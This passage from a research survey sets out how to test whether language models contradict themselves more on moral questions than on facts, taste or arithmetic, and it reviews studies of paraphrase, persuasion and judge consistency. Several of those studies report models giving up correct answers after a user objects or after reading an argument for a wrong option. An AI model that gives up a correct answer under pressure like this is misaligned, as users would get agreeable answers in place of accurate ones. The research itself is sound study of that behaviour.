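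Suppose the rate is 2% for arithmetic, 5% for settled non-moral questions, 20% for contested non-moral questions, 6% for settled moral questions and 24% for contested moral questions. A study that compared only moral dilemmas with sums would report a gap of 22 points. Of these, 3 come from moving from arithmetic to settled non-moral questions, 15 from disagreement about non-moral questions, and 1 from the difference between settled moral and settled non-moral questions. The remaining (24 − 6) − (20 − 5) = 3 points appear only when a question is both moral and contested. The rate for contested moral questions is 4 points higher than for contested non-moral ones, but this includes the 1-point difference that is also present when everyone agrees.

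Whether the 3 points need explaining depends on the choice of scale. The contested rate is exactly four times the settled rate in both rows, so an experimenter who expected disagreement to multiply the flip rate by a constant factor would find nothing left to explain, while one who expected it to add a fixed number of points would still find the 3 points. Neither scale is obviously right, so the experimenter should choose one before seeing the results. A much higher rate for contested moral questions, such as 40%, would stand out on both scales.

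Much of the moral material for this comparison already exists. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses 587 moral scenarios with low ambiguity and 680 with high ambiguity to test whether verdicts change with the order of presentation. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) uses 85 short moral stories with published human ratings of wrongness and 20 new ones, ranging from acceptable acts through contested cases to clear violations. Ratings are more useful than a simple label because they show how contested each story is.

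The table measures only consistency, so a model that approved of the nurse's theft under every wording would have a corrected rate of zero, even if the theft was wrong.

### Matching length, difficulty and closeness to a tie

A longer question contains more words that an experimenter can change and that can affect a model's answer. A 400-word question about a family quarrel is therefore a poor match for "17 × 24 = 408". Liga and colleagues addressed this by writing short phrases on different subjects from the same sentence templates. One moral pair contrasted comforting and mocking a crying child at the playground, while an aesthetic pair contrasted trimming and hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion. The two phrases in each pair also had the same number of tokens.

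Difficulty matters because a model that is guessing has no firm answer to keep. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, put factual and moral questions into the same two-option format and balanced the correct answers between A and B. Their nine models averaged 69.1% correct on the factual questions but 50.3% on the moral ones, where guessing would give 50%. The moral questions were therefore harder, at least by the benchmark's answer key. Kim and Flanigan checked whether this explained their results in two ways that are worth copying. They repeated the analysis on answers to which a model gave a probability above 0.9, and again on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed.

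The most important thing to match is closeness to a tie. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured it by asking each question many times and calculating:

closeness = 1 − |2*p* − 1|

Here *p* is the share of answers on one side. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the answers agree. Huang and Zhang studied how often models change a moral verdict when a user objects, compared with the same conversation without the objection. For two typical objections, the effect was 37 to 40 percentage points larger on questions near a tie than on questions where the model always gave the same answer.

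Easy arithmetic is poorly suited to this comparison. Current models get 17 × 24 right under almost any wording, so their accuracy is at ceiling. A 2% flip rate on such questions would be consistent with a weak bias, or with a strong one that rarely changes the answer because the model is so certain of it.

Huang and Zhang got around this by adjusting the arithmetic problems to each model. The problems update two counters by a fixed rule over repeated rounds, then ask whether one counter is above or below a threshold. The researchers first collected the model's own estimates of the counter, then set the threshold among them, where the model should be undecided. This didn't work for every model. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 22 of 24 questions right after 128 rounds, which left no usable near-ties. The arithmetic experiment included only six of the study's eleven models.

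On these problems, as on the moral questions, the model is close to a tie between answers, but for a different reason. It has lost track of a calculation, and no sources contain conflicting claims about the counter. This makes the problems useful in this experiment, because they show how a model behaves near a tie when inherited conflict can't be the cause.

### Comparing susceptibility instead of flips

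Matching reduces the problem of ties, but comparing susceptibility deals with it more directly because it measures the shift a form causes separately from the starting stance.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, make the same distinction for factual questions where a user suggests a wrong answer. They measure the gap, which is the model's initial lead for its own answer over the suggested one, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can flip to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A model that rarely flips may therefore be hard to push, or it may just have started with a large gap. Yao and colleagues sort questions into five groups by gap and compare suggestions within each group.

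An experimenter can apply this idea to equivalent forms by converting each form's probability to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and subtracting one from the other. Under Huang's formula, the difference is 2*m*/*s*, where *m* is the susceptibility and *s* the decisiveness, so it does not depend on the stance. In the earlier example, where *m* and *s* were both 0.2, the difference is 2 at every stance, even though the forms conflicted far more often near a tie.

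Log-odds require accurate probabilities, which are not available for many commercial models. Estimating these probabilities from repeated answers works poorly when a model almost always gives the same answer. Huang and Zhang note that even 21 identical answers are compatible with a 13% chance of the other answer. The comparison therefore still needs near-ties in every subject, including arithmetic.

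The other drawback is that a large 2*m*/*s* can mean high susceptibility or just high decisiveness. To separate them, the experimenter also needs numerical ratings. For moral questions these could be ratings of acceptability, and for facts and sums, ratings of how likely the statement is to be true. A point on one scale may not mean the same as a point on the other, so it would be wise to report the log-odds too and check whether the ratings and the log-odds lead to the same conclusion.

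### What matching on ties can remove

Matching questions by how close the model is to a tie between answers seriously risks removing part of the effect under study, because rival moral traditions may make a model contradict itself by bringing it close to a tie.

Suppose a model is near a tie on 40 of 100 moral questions but only 20 of 100 non-moral ones. On every subject, it flips its answer on 50% of the near-ties and 5% of the other questions. Its overall flip rate is then 23% on the moral questions and 14% on the non-moral ones, a difference of 9 points. The difference falls to zero once the experimenter matches the questions on closeness to a tie.

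Whether that zero is informative depends on why there were 20 more moral near-ties. If the experimenter happened to pick harder moral questions, matching corrected a mistake. But if the extra near-ties came from Kantians and utilitarians contradicting each other in the training text, matching removed the inherited effect and made brittleness appear to explain all of the moral incoherence.

A sensible compromise is to match questions first on properties that don't depend on the model, such as length, format and how much people disagree, and then report the moral excess both before and after matching on ties. The first figure includes any effect that comes from making the model undecided. The second shows whether the model is also more susceptible on moral questions when it is equally undecided. Kim and Flanigan's filter for confident answers could also hide an inherited conflict, since a model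 with a strongly inherited one may give few confident answers.

### Adding source cues in every subject

Equivalent forms and ties show how often answers change, but the inheritance hypothesis also predicts the direction of the change. To test this, the experimenter can present each question in its original wording and in a neutral rewording, each with no cue, a cue for one source, and a cue for its rival. This makes six prompts per question.

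The cue could be a single opening line. For the question about the dying patient, one version might mention a reading group on natural law and the sanctity of life, and the other a reading group on welfare and expected utility. For the question about the invention of radio, the groups might study the history of British or Russian science. For the question about *Guernica*, the line could mention Renaissance harmony or political modernism. The arithmetic questions would use the same lines, which should not change the answer to a multiplication problem. A line about a reading group that meets on Thursdays would show the effect of an extra sentence by itself. Yao and colleagues include a similar control, a sentence that mentions one of the possible answers without endorsing it.

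Before running the test, the experimenter should write down which verdict each source favors. Suppose switching between opposite cues changes 36 verdicts on 100 contested moral questions, 30 in the predicted direction and 6 in the other. The net effect is 24. If neutral rewording changes 15 verdicts, 8 one way and 7 the other, the net effect is only 1, even though the model is clearly brittle. A raw count of changed verdicts would mix the cues' directional effect with this brittleness. Repeating the calculation for factual, aesthetic and arithmetic questions would show whether cues have more effect on moral questions or a similar effect wherever sources disagree.

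The cues may also move a model closer to or further from a tie between verdicts, which changes how many verdicts the rewording flips. The effect of rewording should therefore be compared across cues in log-odds.

A harder problem is that a model may change its verdict to agree with the reading group, or because it interprets the line as an instruction to argue like a natural lawyer. Using only a tradition's vocabulary, without mentioning an audience, reduces this risk, but this cue may be too weak. In Li and colleagues' experiment, writing in a novel's style did not bring back the novel's facts. It therefore seems better to run both versions.

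*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) is a partial precedent. It compared ratings of moral stories across nine languages, using 15 stories whose moral point depended on institutions and 9 control stories whose moral point did not. If language had acted as a cue to its speakers' experience of institutions, ratings should have varied more across languages for the first set, but the variation did not differ between the sets. With only 9 control stories, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. Its best feature is that the control stories were also moral, so the test did not rely on comparing morality with another subject.

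### Relating flips to disagreement between sources

Sorting questions into "settled" and "contested" throws away information, since some disputes are much more evenly balanced than others. A regression can use the full range. Let *F* be the noise-corrected flip rate on a question, *D* the amount of disagreement between sources, from 0 to 1, and *M* equal to 1 for moral questions and 0 for others:

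*F* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*D* + *b*₂*M* + *b*₃*DM*

The coefficient *b*₁ is how much flips increase with disagreement on non-moral questions, and *b*₃ is how much steeper that increase is on moral ones. *b*₂ is how many more flips moral questions produce when nobody disagrees. If *D* could only be 0 or 1, the invented rates above would give *b*₀ = 5, *b*₁ = 15, *b*₂ = 1 and *b*₃ = 3, so the table is a simple case of the same analysis. Further terms can account for length and difficulty.

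Measuring *D* is the hard part. A survey measures how much people disagree, but a model learns from published text, and some groups publish far more than others. Counting verdicts in a sample of the training documents would be better, but this is possible only if the developer has released them. The most reliable method is to create the disagreement in the training data, as Krestnikov did with right and wrong solutions to math problems. That gives an exact value of *D*, though only for small models and artificial subjects.

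The regression should also measure disagreement between communities separately from disagreement within them. Suppose two moral questions each divide people evenly overall. On the first, 95% of one community and 5% of the other think the act is permissible. On the second, each community is evenly split. A simple measure of disagreement would score the two questions the same, but a cue for one community should change the verdict only on the first. Disagreement within communities is closer to what value pluralists expect.

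Errors in measuring *D* tend to flatten the slope. If moral disagreement comes from careful surveys and factual disagreement from rough guesses, the slope for facts will be flatter for that reason alone, and *b*₃ will look positive even if disagreement has the same effect on every subject. The experimenter should therefore measure *D* the same way for every subject, even though excellent moral data already exist.

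### Questions, forms and repeats

Each answer in this experiment varies for several reasons at once. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and ratings, divides the variation into components. If an answer counts as 1 for one verdict and 0 for the other, the main components for a single model are:

- **Question.** The model permits some acts and condemns others. This variation is legitimate.
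- **Form.** One form pushes answers the same way on every question, as a bias toward the word "no" does.
- **Question by form.** A form changes the answers to some questions but not others. A paraphrase that accidentally contains a source cue would contribute here.
- **Repeat.** The answer changes when the prompt is identical.

The experimenter estimates the components separately for each subject and compares the two that involve form. With many forms, the average noise-corrected flip rate is twice the sum of these two components, so this analysis agrees with the simpler comparison of flip rates but gives more detail about the cause. The two components can be separated only if every question appears in the same set of forms, such as both orders of the answer words. If each question has its own paraphrases, as in the arrangement that *Brittlebench* (2026) describes, the forms are nested within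 questions and the two components merge.

Estimating the components by comparing averages inflates them. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out that each prompt's average still contains random noise, which then looks like an effect of the prompt. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to both forms of a question, and it answers each form ten times. The two observed averages will differ by chance, and the squared difference will average 0.05, even though the true value is zero. The error is largest near ties, so it would especially exaggerate the difference between contested and settled questions. A mixed-effects model, which estimates all the components together, avoids most of this error.

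*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to show that varying the prompt and model improves reliability more than repeating one prompt. Three models scored 120 pieces of writing, using four versions of the instructions. Five runs of the same model and prompt agreed closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93. But a single score had a reliability of only 0.74 once prompts and models counted as sources of error. Five runs of the same model and prompt raised this to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

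Real data can show a similar pattern. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analyzed a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as allocating calls according to how much each source contributed to the variance, which mostly meant asking more questions.

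The sample in this experiment is therefore the set of questions, however many calls each one receives. By this rule, which Huang follows, even 1.35 million calls amount to at most 18 independent cases. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for what goes wrong otherwise. If answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ and there are *n* of them per question, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of:

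1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

With 200 questions, 100 calls per question and a correlation of 0.5 between calls on the same question, the design effect is 50.5. The 20,000 calls are therefore equivalent to about 400 independent ones, and treating them all as independent would make the margin of error look about a seventh of its actual size.

The 3-point difference in the invented example would therefore be hard to detect. Suppose the corrected rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points in all four cells of the table. With 18 questions per cell, the standard error of the final difference is about 14 points. With 200, it is still more than 4. Only with about 1,600 questions per cell does it fall to 1.5, which would make 3 points just distinguishable from zero. A small study could detect a large moral excess but couldn't rule out a small one.

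If an experiment uses only two wordings, its results are about those two wordings, however many questions it includes. Kishore suggests six to ten wordings.

### Checking that the rewordings are equivalent

All of these calculations assume that the forms call for the same answer. Researchers disagree about how much can change before that stops being true. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) allows only typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, and treats a fully paraphrased prompt as a new measuring instrument. Messing allows different wordings but requires the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the amount of reasoning to stay the same. Kishore warns that a paraphrase that changes the criteria creates false inconsistency, while near-identical paraphrases hide real inconsistency. For this experiment,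 it seems best to include both light and heavy rewordings and keep their results separate, with changes of answer format as another factor.

People then need to check the rewordings before testing any model on them. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add irrelevant details to moral stories, and two experts independently checked whether the additions had changed anything that mattered. After 30 stories, the experts agreed almost completely. Kilov and colleagues also require changes that could distract a model, because consistency under a trivial edit is weak evidence.

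Liga and colleagues were stricter about keeping the subjects separate. Five annotators rated how far each pair involved morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence, without knowing its category. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators saw the intended kind of standard and agreed on which version was better, and if the moral ratings fitted the category. This left 227 of 242 pairs. Without such a check, a question about a vandalized painting might count as aesthetic even though most readers see it as moral.

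Even a small share of faulty rewordings matters, because the effect being measured may also be small. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the two reviewers agreed that every rewording kept the central conflict, but 94% passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording. If 6% of moral rewordings contained a change that justified a new verdict, and the arithmetic ones contained none, those faulty rewordings could add as much as 6 percentage points to the moral flip rate.

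For moral questions, the choice of reviewers also matters, since utilitarians might approve a rewording that turns letting a patient die into killing. A panel drawn from rival traditions, in which any member can veto a pair, would lose some usable questions but avoid this problem. The experimenter should also slip in a few pairs with real moral differences, to check that the reviewers read closely enough to notice them.

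## What comparisons across subjects have found

The widest comparison between moral and non-moral questions comes from an experiment on persuasion. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models abandon a correct answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. They used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

In the experiment, a model first wrote an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong option. The researchers instructed it to attack the other options and not to use words like "however". The model then answered the question normally in a new conversation. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it the argument and asked again for the correct answer. In half of the conditions, they also told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, which raised the flip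 rate by 7.1 percentage points on average.

The seven models tested abandoned correct answers at very different rates. When the argument was anonymous, the rate was 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B, 23.4% for GPT-5.1 and 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Rates also varied by subject. The rates below are averages over all models, argument lengths and both ways of presenting the argument. The last column shows the average for the two moral subjects (about 77%) minus each non-moral subject's rate.

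| Subject | Correct answers abandoned | Moral average minus this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disputes | 80.8% | |
| Security studies | 80.6% | −3 points |
| Professional law | 74.7% | 3 points |
| Moral scenarios | 74.1% | |
| Virology | 69.2% | 8 points |
| Global facts | 62.6% | 15 points |
| Econometrics | 59.2% | 18 points |
| High school physics | 36.1% | 41 points |
| Elementary mathematics | 20.9% | 57 points |

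Answers to moral questions were 57 points less stable than answers in elementary mathematics, but slightly more stable than answers in security studies, so the size of any moral excess depends on the baseline. Stability varied widely between subjects, but this variation didn't separate moral questions from the rest. Eight of the ten most stable subjects were in science, technology or mathematics, while law, security and public relations were among the least stable, along with ethics.

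MMLU also has a business ethics section, which is among neither the ten most vulnerable subjects nor the ten most stable. Its rate must therefore lie between 38.4% and 59.2%, no higher than the rate for econometrics. Many of its questions test textbook vocabulary, so they may not really be moral questions, but the same worry applies to the moral disputes section, where many questions ask what a particular philosopher argued.

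### Why the mathematics gap is hard to interpret

Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that models' answers to formal problems are more stable because each problem has a single answer that a model can verify. An argument that 17 × 24 = 418 must contain a mistake, which a model can find by redoing the multiplication. A bad argument about military deterrence may contain no mistake that is as easy to find. They also found that models were more willing to write arguments for wrong answers in the subjects with higher flip rates. Ambiguous questions and plausible wrong options could explain both the higher flip rates and the greater willingness.

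Neither explanation involves rival traditions, and the experiment cannot test for them. The arguments add content to the conversation, so the two prompts are not equivalent. A model that changes its answer after a clever argument may be too easily persuaded, but it has not contradicted itself the way Sonnet 4.5 did when it answered "no" to both approving and opposing.

Every question also had an answer key, and only correct answers counted. In the moral scenarios, the model has to identify which of two short stories describes something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards, so the questions are settled by design. The results therefore provide little evidence about abortion or assisted dying, where the fragmentation hypothesis predicts the most incoherence.

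The researchers did not match subjects for difficulty, and keeping only correct answers makes that problem worse. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40. It will get about 70 right, about 10 of them by luck. If it knows only 20 answers and guesses the rest, it will get about 40 right, half of them by luck, and an argument should easily get it to abandon those guesses. Nikeghbal and colleagues found signs of this, as the answers that models later abandoned had contained more hedging from the start.

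Other features of the experiment limit what the rates can show:

- The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, although the prompts allowed thinking before answering. Reasoning might help more with algebra than with ethics, or the reverse.
- They report no condition in which they simply repeated the question without an argument, so the flip rates include whatever would have changed anyway.
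- The subject rates average over very different models. They don't reveal whether GPT-5.1 shows the same pattern as Llama-3.1-8B, which flipped on nearly everything.
- Each subject had only 36 questions. The published margins of error, about 2 points, would require the questions within a subject to have remarkably similar flip rates, so small differences between subjects deserve little weight.

In a related test, models read ten-sentence arguments written by other models. Which model was challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variance in flip rates, and the subject accounted for 9.3%. Models could still flip more often on moral questions than on other subjects, but any such difference would be part of that 9.3%.

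### Paraphrased facts and sums

Rewording is a closer test of brittleness because it adds no argument. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase questions from two factual collections, SimpleQA (obscure facts) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and two mathematical ones, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). They then discarded any paraphrases that stayed too close to the original wording or failed two automatic checks of meaning.

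The models answered without random sampling. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of the same question produced answers with different grades. The possible grades were "correct" and "incorrect", plus "not attempted" for the factual questions.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 19% | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
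| GPT-4.1-mini | 9% | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16% | 18% | 17% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2% | 17% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 3% | 16% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 5% | 21% | 23% | 13% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 22% | 19% | 16% | 11% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 20% | 23% | 12% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 17% | 15% | 11% | 4% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 18% | 13% | 9% | 3% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 17% | 13% | 9% | 5% |

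Most of the larger models were less consistent on facts than on mathematics. The smallest, Qwen-3 0.6B, was least consistent on school word problems, which suggests that arithmetic is a stable baseline only for models that can do it.

The low SimpleQA figures for Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B are misleading. Those models declined to answer about 96% and 97% of the questions in their original wording, so they had few opportunities to contradict themselves. GPT-4o declined 56%, and some of its 16% figure must come from answering one wording and declining another. SimpleQA grades declined answers separately from correct and incorrect ones, but the mathematical questions had no such third grade, so part of the gap between facts and mathematics may come from the grading.

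Reasoning affected the subjects differently. Turning it on in Qwen-3 32B reduced the disagreement from 5% to 1% on MATH-500 and from 13% to 8% on TruthfulQA. The disagreement rose slightly, from 17% to 19%, on SimpleQA, where longer reasoning will not supply a fact the model never learned.

Some of the apparent brittleness in arithmetic probably came from faulty paraphrases. Human checkers agreed with the automatic checks on only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to confirm each paraphrase, GPT-4.1's answer to the original wording differed from its usual answer to the paraphrases on 2.0% of problems, down from 3.1%. For the weaker Llama-3 8B, the rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Poor paraphrases matter most when a model's answers rarely change with wording, so they could distort an arithmetic baseline more than a moral result.

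Of the GSM8K problems that each model in the table first got right, it got between 1.9% (GPT-4.1) and 16.0% wrong on most paraphrases. In the persuasion experiment, Nikeghbal and colleagues found an average loss of 20.9% in elementary mathematics. Wrong arguments therefore probably mislead models much more than new wordings do, though the two studies used different models and problems.

Faghih and colleagues did not test moral questions, but the Reddit study also tested GPT-4.1 and found that retelling a whole post changed 17.2% of its verdicts. On SimpleQA, the model's answer to the original question differed from its usual answer to the paraphrases 13.9% of the time. A Reddit post is much longer than a trivia question and had five possible outcomes instead of three, and the factual study reports no noise floor to subtract. The 3-point difference is therefore not evidence that GPT-4.1 is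 less consistent on moral questions, though these differences between the tests could easily hide a true excess of 10 points.

### Rewording costs after subtracting repeats

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured the noise floor in *JudgeSense*, a study of models used as "judges" to assess text, often the output of other models. They gave each of 25 judges the same item under two wordings of the instructions, along with exact repeats. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

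The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on exact repeats minus its agreement across the two wordings. For questions with two possible answers, this difference estimates the noise-corrected rate defined earlier, (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Task | Possible answers | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same ratings, sorted into high and low | 2 | 7.4 points |
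| Decide whether a statement is accurate | 2 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 2 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 2 | 3.4 points |

Coherence appeared about three times as fragile as factual accuracy, partly because judges rated it on a five-point scale. When the researchers sorted the same ratings into high and low, the measured fragility fell by nearly three-fifths, though a different cutoff would have changed that share. The same problem affects moral comparisons. If moral questions use a seven-point scale of wrongness and factual questions use "true" and "false", the difference in scales alone will make the moral answers look less consistent.

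Judging a summary or a response is an evaluation, though not a moral one. With two answer options, the losses were 7.4 and 4.5 points on the two evaluative tasks and 5.7 points on facts. This gives little reason to think that models are more brittle on evaluative questions in general. But the preference task included only items on which human voters had a clear majority, so it left out the most contested comparisons.

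Models from the same company share much of their training, so the 25 judges are not fully independent evidence. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a loss above their chosen threshold of 2 points only for coherence and factual accuracy. They included no OpenAI models, and no independent reviewer checked that the pairs of instructions asked for the same judgment.

Their results also show a problem with subtracting noise. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and inside an agent harness, software that here passed it the items in batches of fifty. On coherence, its agreement with itself on exact repeats fell from 99.8% to 68.4% inside the harness. Its agreement across wordings fell by less, so the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. Random noise pulls the probabilities under both wordings toward each other, which reduces the measured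 difference even though the model has not become more robust.

The researchers therefore left out results where agreement on repeats was below 90%. Comparisons between subjects seem to need the same precaution. If a model is noisier on moral questions, its corrected moral flip rate could look low even when wording strongly affects its answers.

### Taste in pop songs

Studies of aesthetic judgment often measure a different property, agreement between models. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had models compare K-pop songs and music videos by 14 girl groups. Six versions of audio models judged 373 songs, and 28 versions of vision models judged 278 muted videos. Each model compared every pair of songs or videos by the same group in both orders, five times per order, and the researchers turned the results into rankings.

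The researchers measured agreement between the models' rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 for songs and from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos. These figures aren't directly comparable, since *W* depends partly on the number of models. When they are converted to an average correlation between two models, the ranges are about −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and 0.45 to 0.76 for videos, so the gap remains. The researchers could also infer almost nothing about the ranking of the videos from the ranking of the corresponding songs.

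None of this measures whether a model contradicts itself. If one model preferred "Hold On Tight" to "Next Level" under every wording and another always preferred "Next Level", they would disagree with each other, but each would be consistent. Ten models that always chose the second option would agree with one another every time, but each would reverse its verdict whenever the order changed.

Agreement depends partly on consistency, because a model that chooses at random cannot reliably agree with anyone. The weak agreement about songs might therefore mean that the audio models have stable but different tastes, or that they have hardly any stable taste. Wang and colleagues combined both orders and all five repeats into one ranking, which is a sensible way to study taste but averages out the contradictions that a test of brittleness would count. They also kept the wording of the question the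 same throughout.

Moral verdicts can also be unusual without being inconsistent. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, consistently took an unusual side on the "Rwanda" dilemma.

### Preferences that don't add up

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested consistency within a model. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and had them estimate what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked about each choice in two ways. In one, they asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. In the other, they presented two items with their prices and asked how far the second price would have to change before the person had no preference between them.

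The answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the flights cost $300 and $350. The first offer leaves the person $100 better off and the second $150. When the model compares the offers directly, it should therefore answer that the second could cost $50 more and still be as good as the first. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person in both cases, which is reasonable for modest sums.

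Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation between repeats cannot explain the larger discrepancies. Depending on the model, the two methods gave detectably different answers in 41.7% to 87.5% of 48 comparisons. The methods clearly favored opposite offers much less often, in 6 of the 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 for GPT-5.5.

The first of these measures favors noisy models. Qwen 3.6 27B had the lowest rate of detectable differences, but on hotels its answers fit a single set of values less well than any other model's. Its answers may have varied so much between repeats that real discrepancies were harder to detect.

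The study shows that a model can give incompatible evaluations in a subject where rival moral traditions are an unlikely cause. It doesn't measure how often rewording a question changes the answer, because the researchers used one wording for each type of question. The answers also don't express the model's own taste, because the task was to predict what someone else would pay.

### Surveys of cultural values

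Surveys of cultural values come closer to moral questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, from "very important" first to "not at all important" first, and separately changed whether the model replied with a number or the text of the option. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the results.

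On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of people in different countries varied with a standard deviation of 0.114. Changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher could conclude that a model is closer to one country than another when the difference came from the order of the options. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. There were also no factual questions in the same formats, so the results cannot show whether answers about values are more fragile than answers about facts.

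Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others. In another experiment, this one on a moral question, Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. The model again ranked the countries when it had to favor one side, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when they added a neutral option.

A forced choice can therefore make indifference look like a moral conviction. The forced answers may also have revealed a slight leaning that the neutral option let the model avoid expressing. Either way, a comparison between subjects needs to offer the same way to avoid choosing on every question. If a model can decline to name an inventor but must decide whose life counts for more, the moral questions will produce more verdicts near a tie, and so more contradictions.

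### The studies side by side

| Study | Subject | What changed | Noise correction | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | 57 exam subjects, some moral | An argument for a wrong answer | None reported | Same multiple-choice format, but not difficulty | Moral subjects flip about as often as security studies and law, and far more than mathematics |
| Faghih and colleagues | Facts and mathematics | Wording of the question | No random sampling, but no repeats reported | None between subjects | Two wordings disagree on 2% to 23% of questions |
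| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Factual accuracy, coherence, relevance, preference | Wording of the instructions | Exact repeats subtracted | Number of answers, for coherence | Rewording costs 3.4 to 18.1 points |
| Wang and colleagues | K-pop songs and videos | The model, with a fixed wording | Five repeats, combined | Same songs when comparing audio with video | Models agree more about videos than songs |
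| Ford and colleagues | Preferences over flights, apartments, hotels | Pricing one item or comparing two | 15 repeats, with margins of error | Same items in both questions | Clear reversals in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons |
| Khan and colleagues | Cultural values | Order and form of the answers | Three repeats, averaged | No second subject | Shifts often exceed the variation between countries |

Subtracting one study's factual flip rate from another's moral flip rate does not isolate the effect of the subject, because the difference also reflects the studies' models, rewordings and answer scales. Any of these can change the result by 10 points or more. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw a change of nearly 11 points just from sorting five ratings into two groups.

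A full comparison would test every subject with the same rewordings in the same models. These six studies provide only part of that. They report how often rewording changes answers about settled facts, corrected for noise, and about mathematics, uncorrected. The Reddit study reports moral flip rates and a noise floor, but includes no non-moral questions. For contested facts, Marjanović and colleagues measured how widely answers varied, but did not reword the questions. The K-pop comparisons don't test rewording for aesthetics, although judgments about the quality of writing are a partial substitute. None of the six studies separates settled from contested moral questions, or tests whether a source cue changes moral verdicts more than factual ones. Other work may have filled some of these gaps.

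Several of these gaps would be easy to fill. Nikeghbal and colleagues have released their materials, so researchers could give the same models the same exam questions, with a paraphrase in place of the argument and an exact repeat for comparison. If the models still changed their answers about as often in moral subjects as in law and security studies, and more often in all of these than in mathematics, that would count against a special moral problem on settled questions. Testing contested moral questions would require a new question set, because an exam with an answer key leaves them out.

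## Which stage of training introduces the inconsistency

Another way to look for inherited conflict is to test the same model before and after post-training. A base model has learned only from its training text, so any conflict it inherited should already affect the base model's verdicts. If a model starts contradicting itself only after post-training, the contradictions must have another cause.

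Base models are hard to question. Given "Is it wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings?", a base model may continue with a second question, as if the first came from a questionnaire. Researchers therefore usually compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, such as "A" and "B". If it gives 2% to each and 96% to other text, comparing only the two answers produces what looks like an even split between two moral views, even though the model was unlikely to give either answer.

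Post-training can also hide a conflict by teaching a model to refuse or hedge, or make one more visible by turning slight leanings into firm verdicts. It can add a conflict if the people who write or rate the answers disagree. A difference between the two stages is therefore much easier to find than to explain.

### Base models on contested topics

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, using models that are now old, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. GPT-4 wrote questions about controversial topics, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. There were about 180 topics with roughly four questions each, and paraphrases and translations brought the total to 8,000. The researchers measured four kinds of consistency:

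- **Paraphrase.** Does the answer stay the same when the wording changes?
- **Topic.** Do answers to related questions agree, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal?
- **Use case.** Does a multiple-choice answer match the side that the model favors when it writes arguments?
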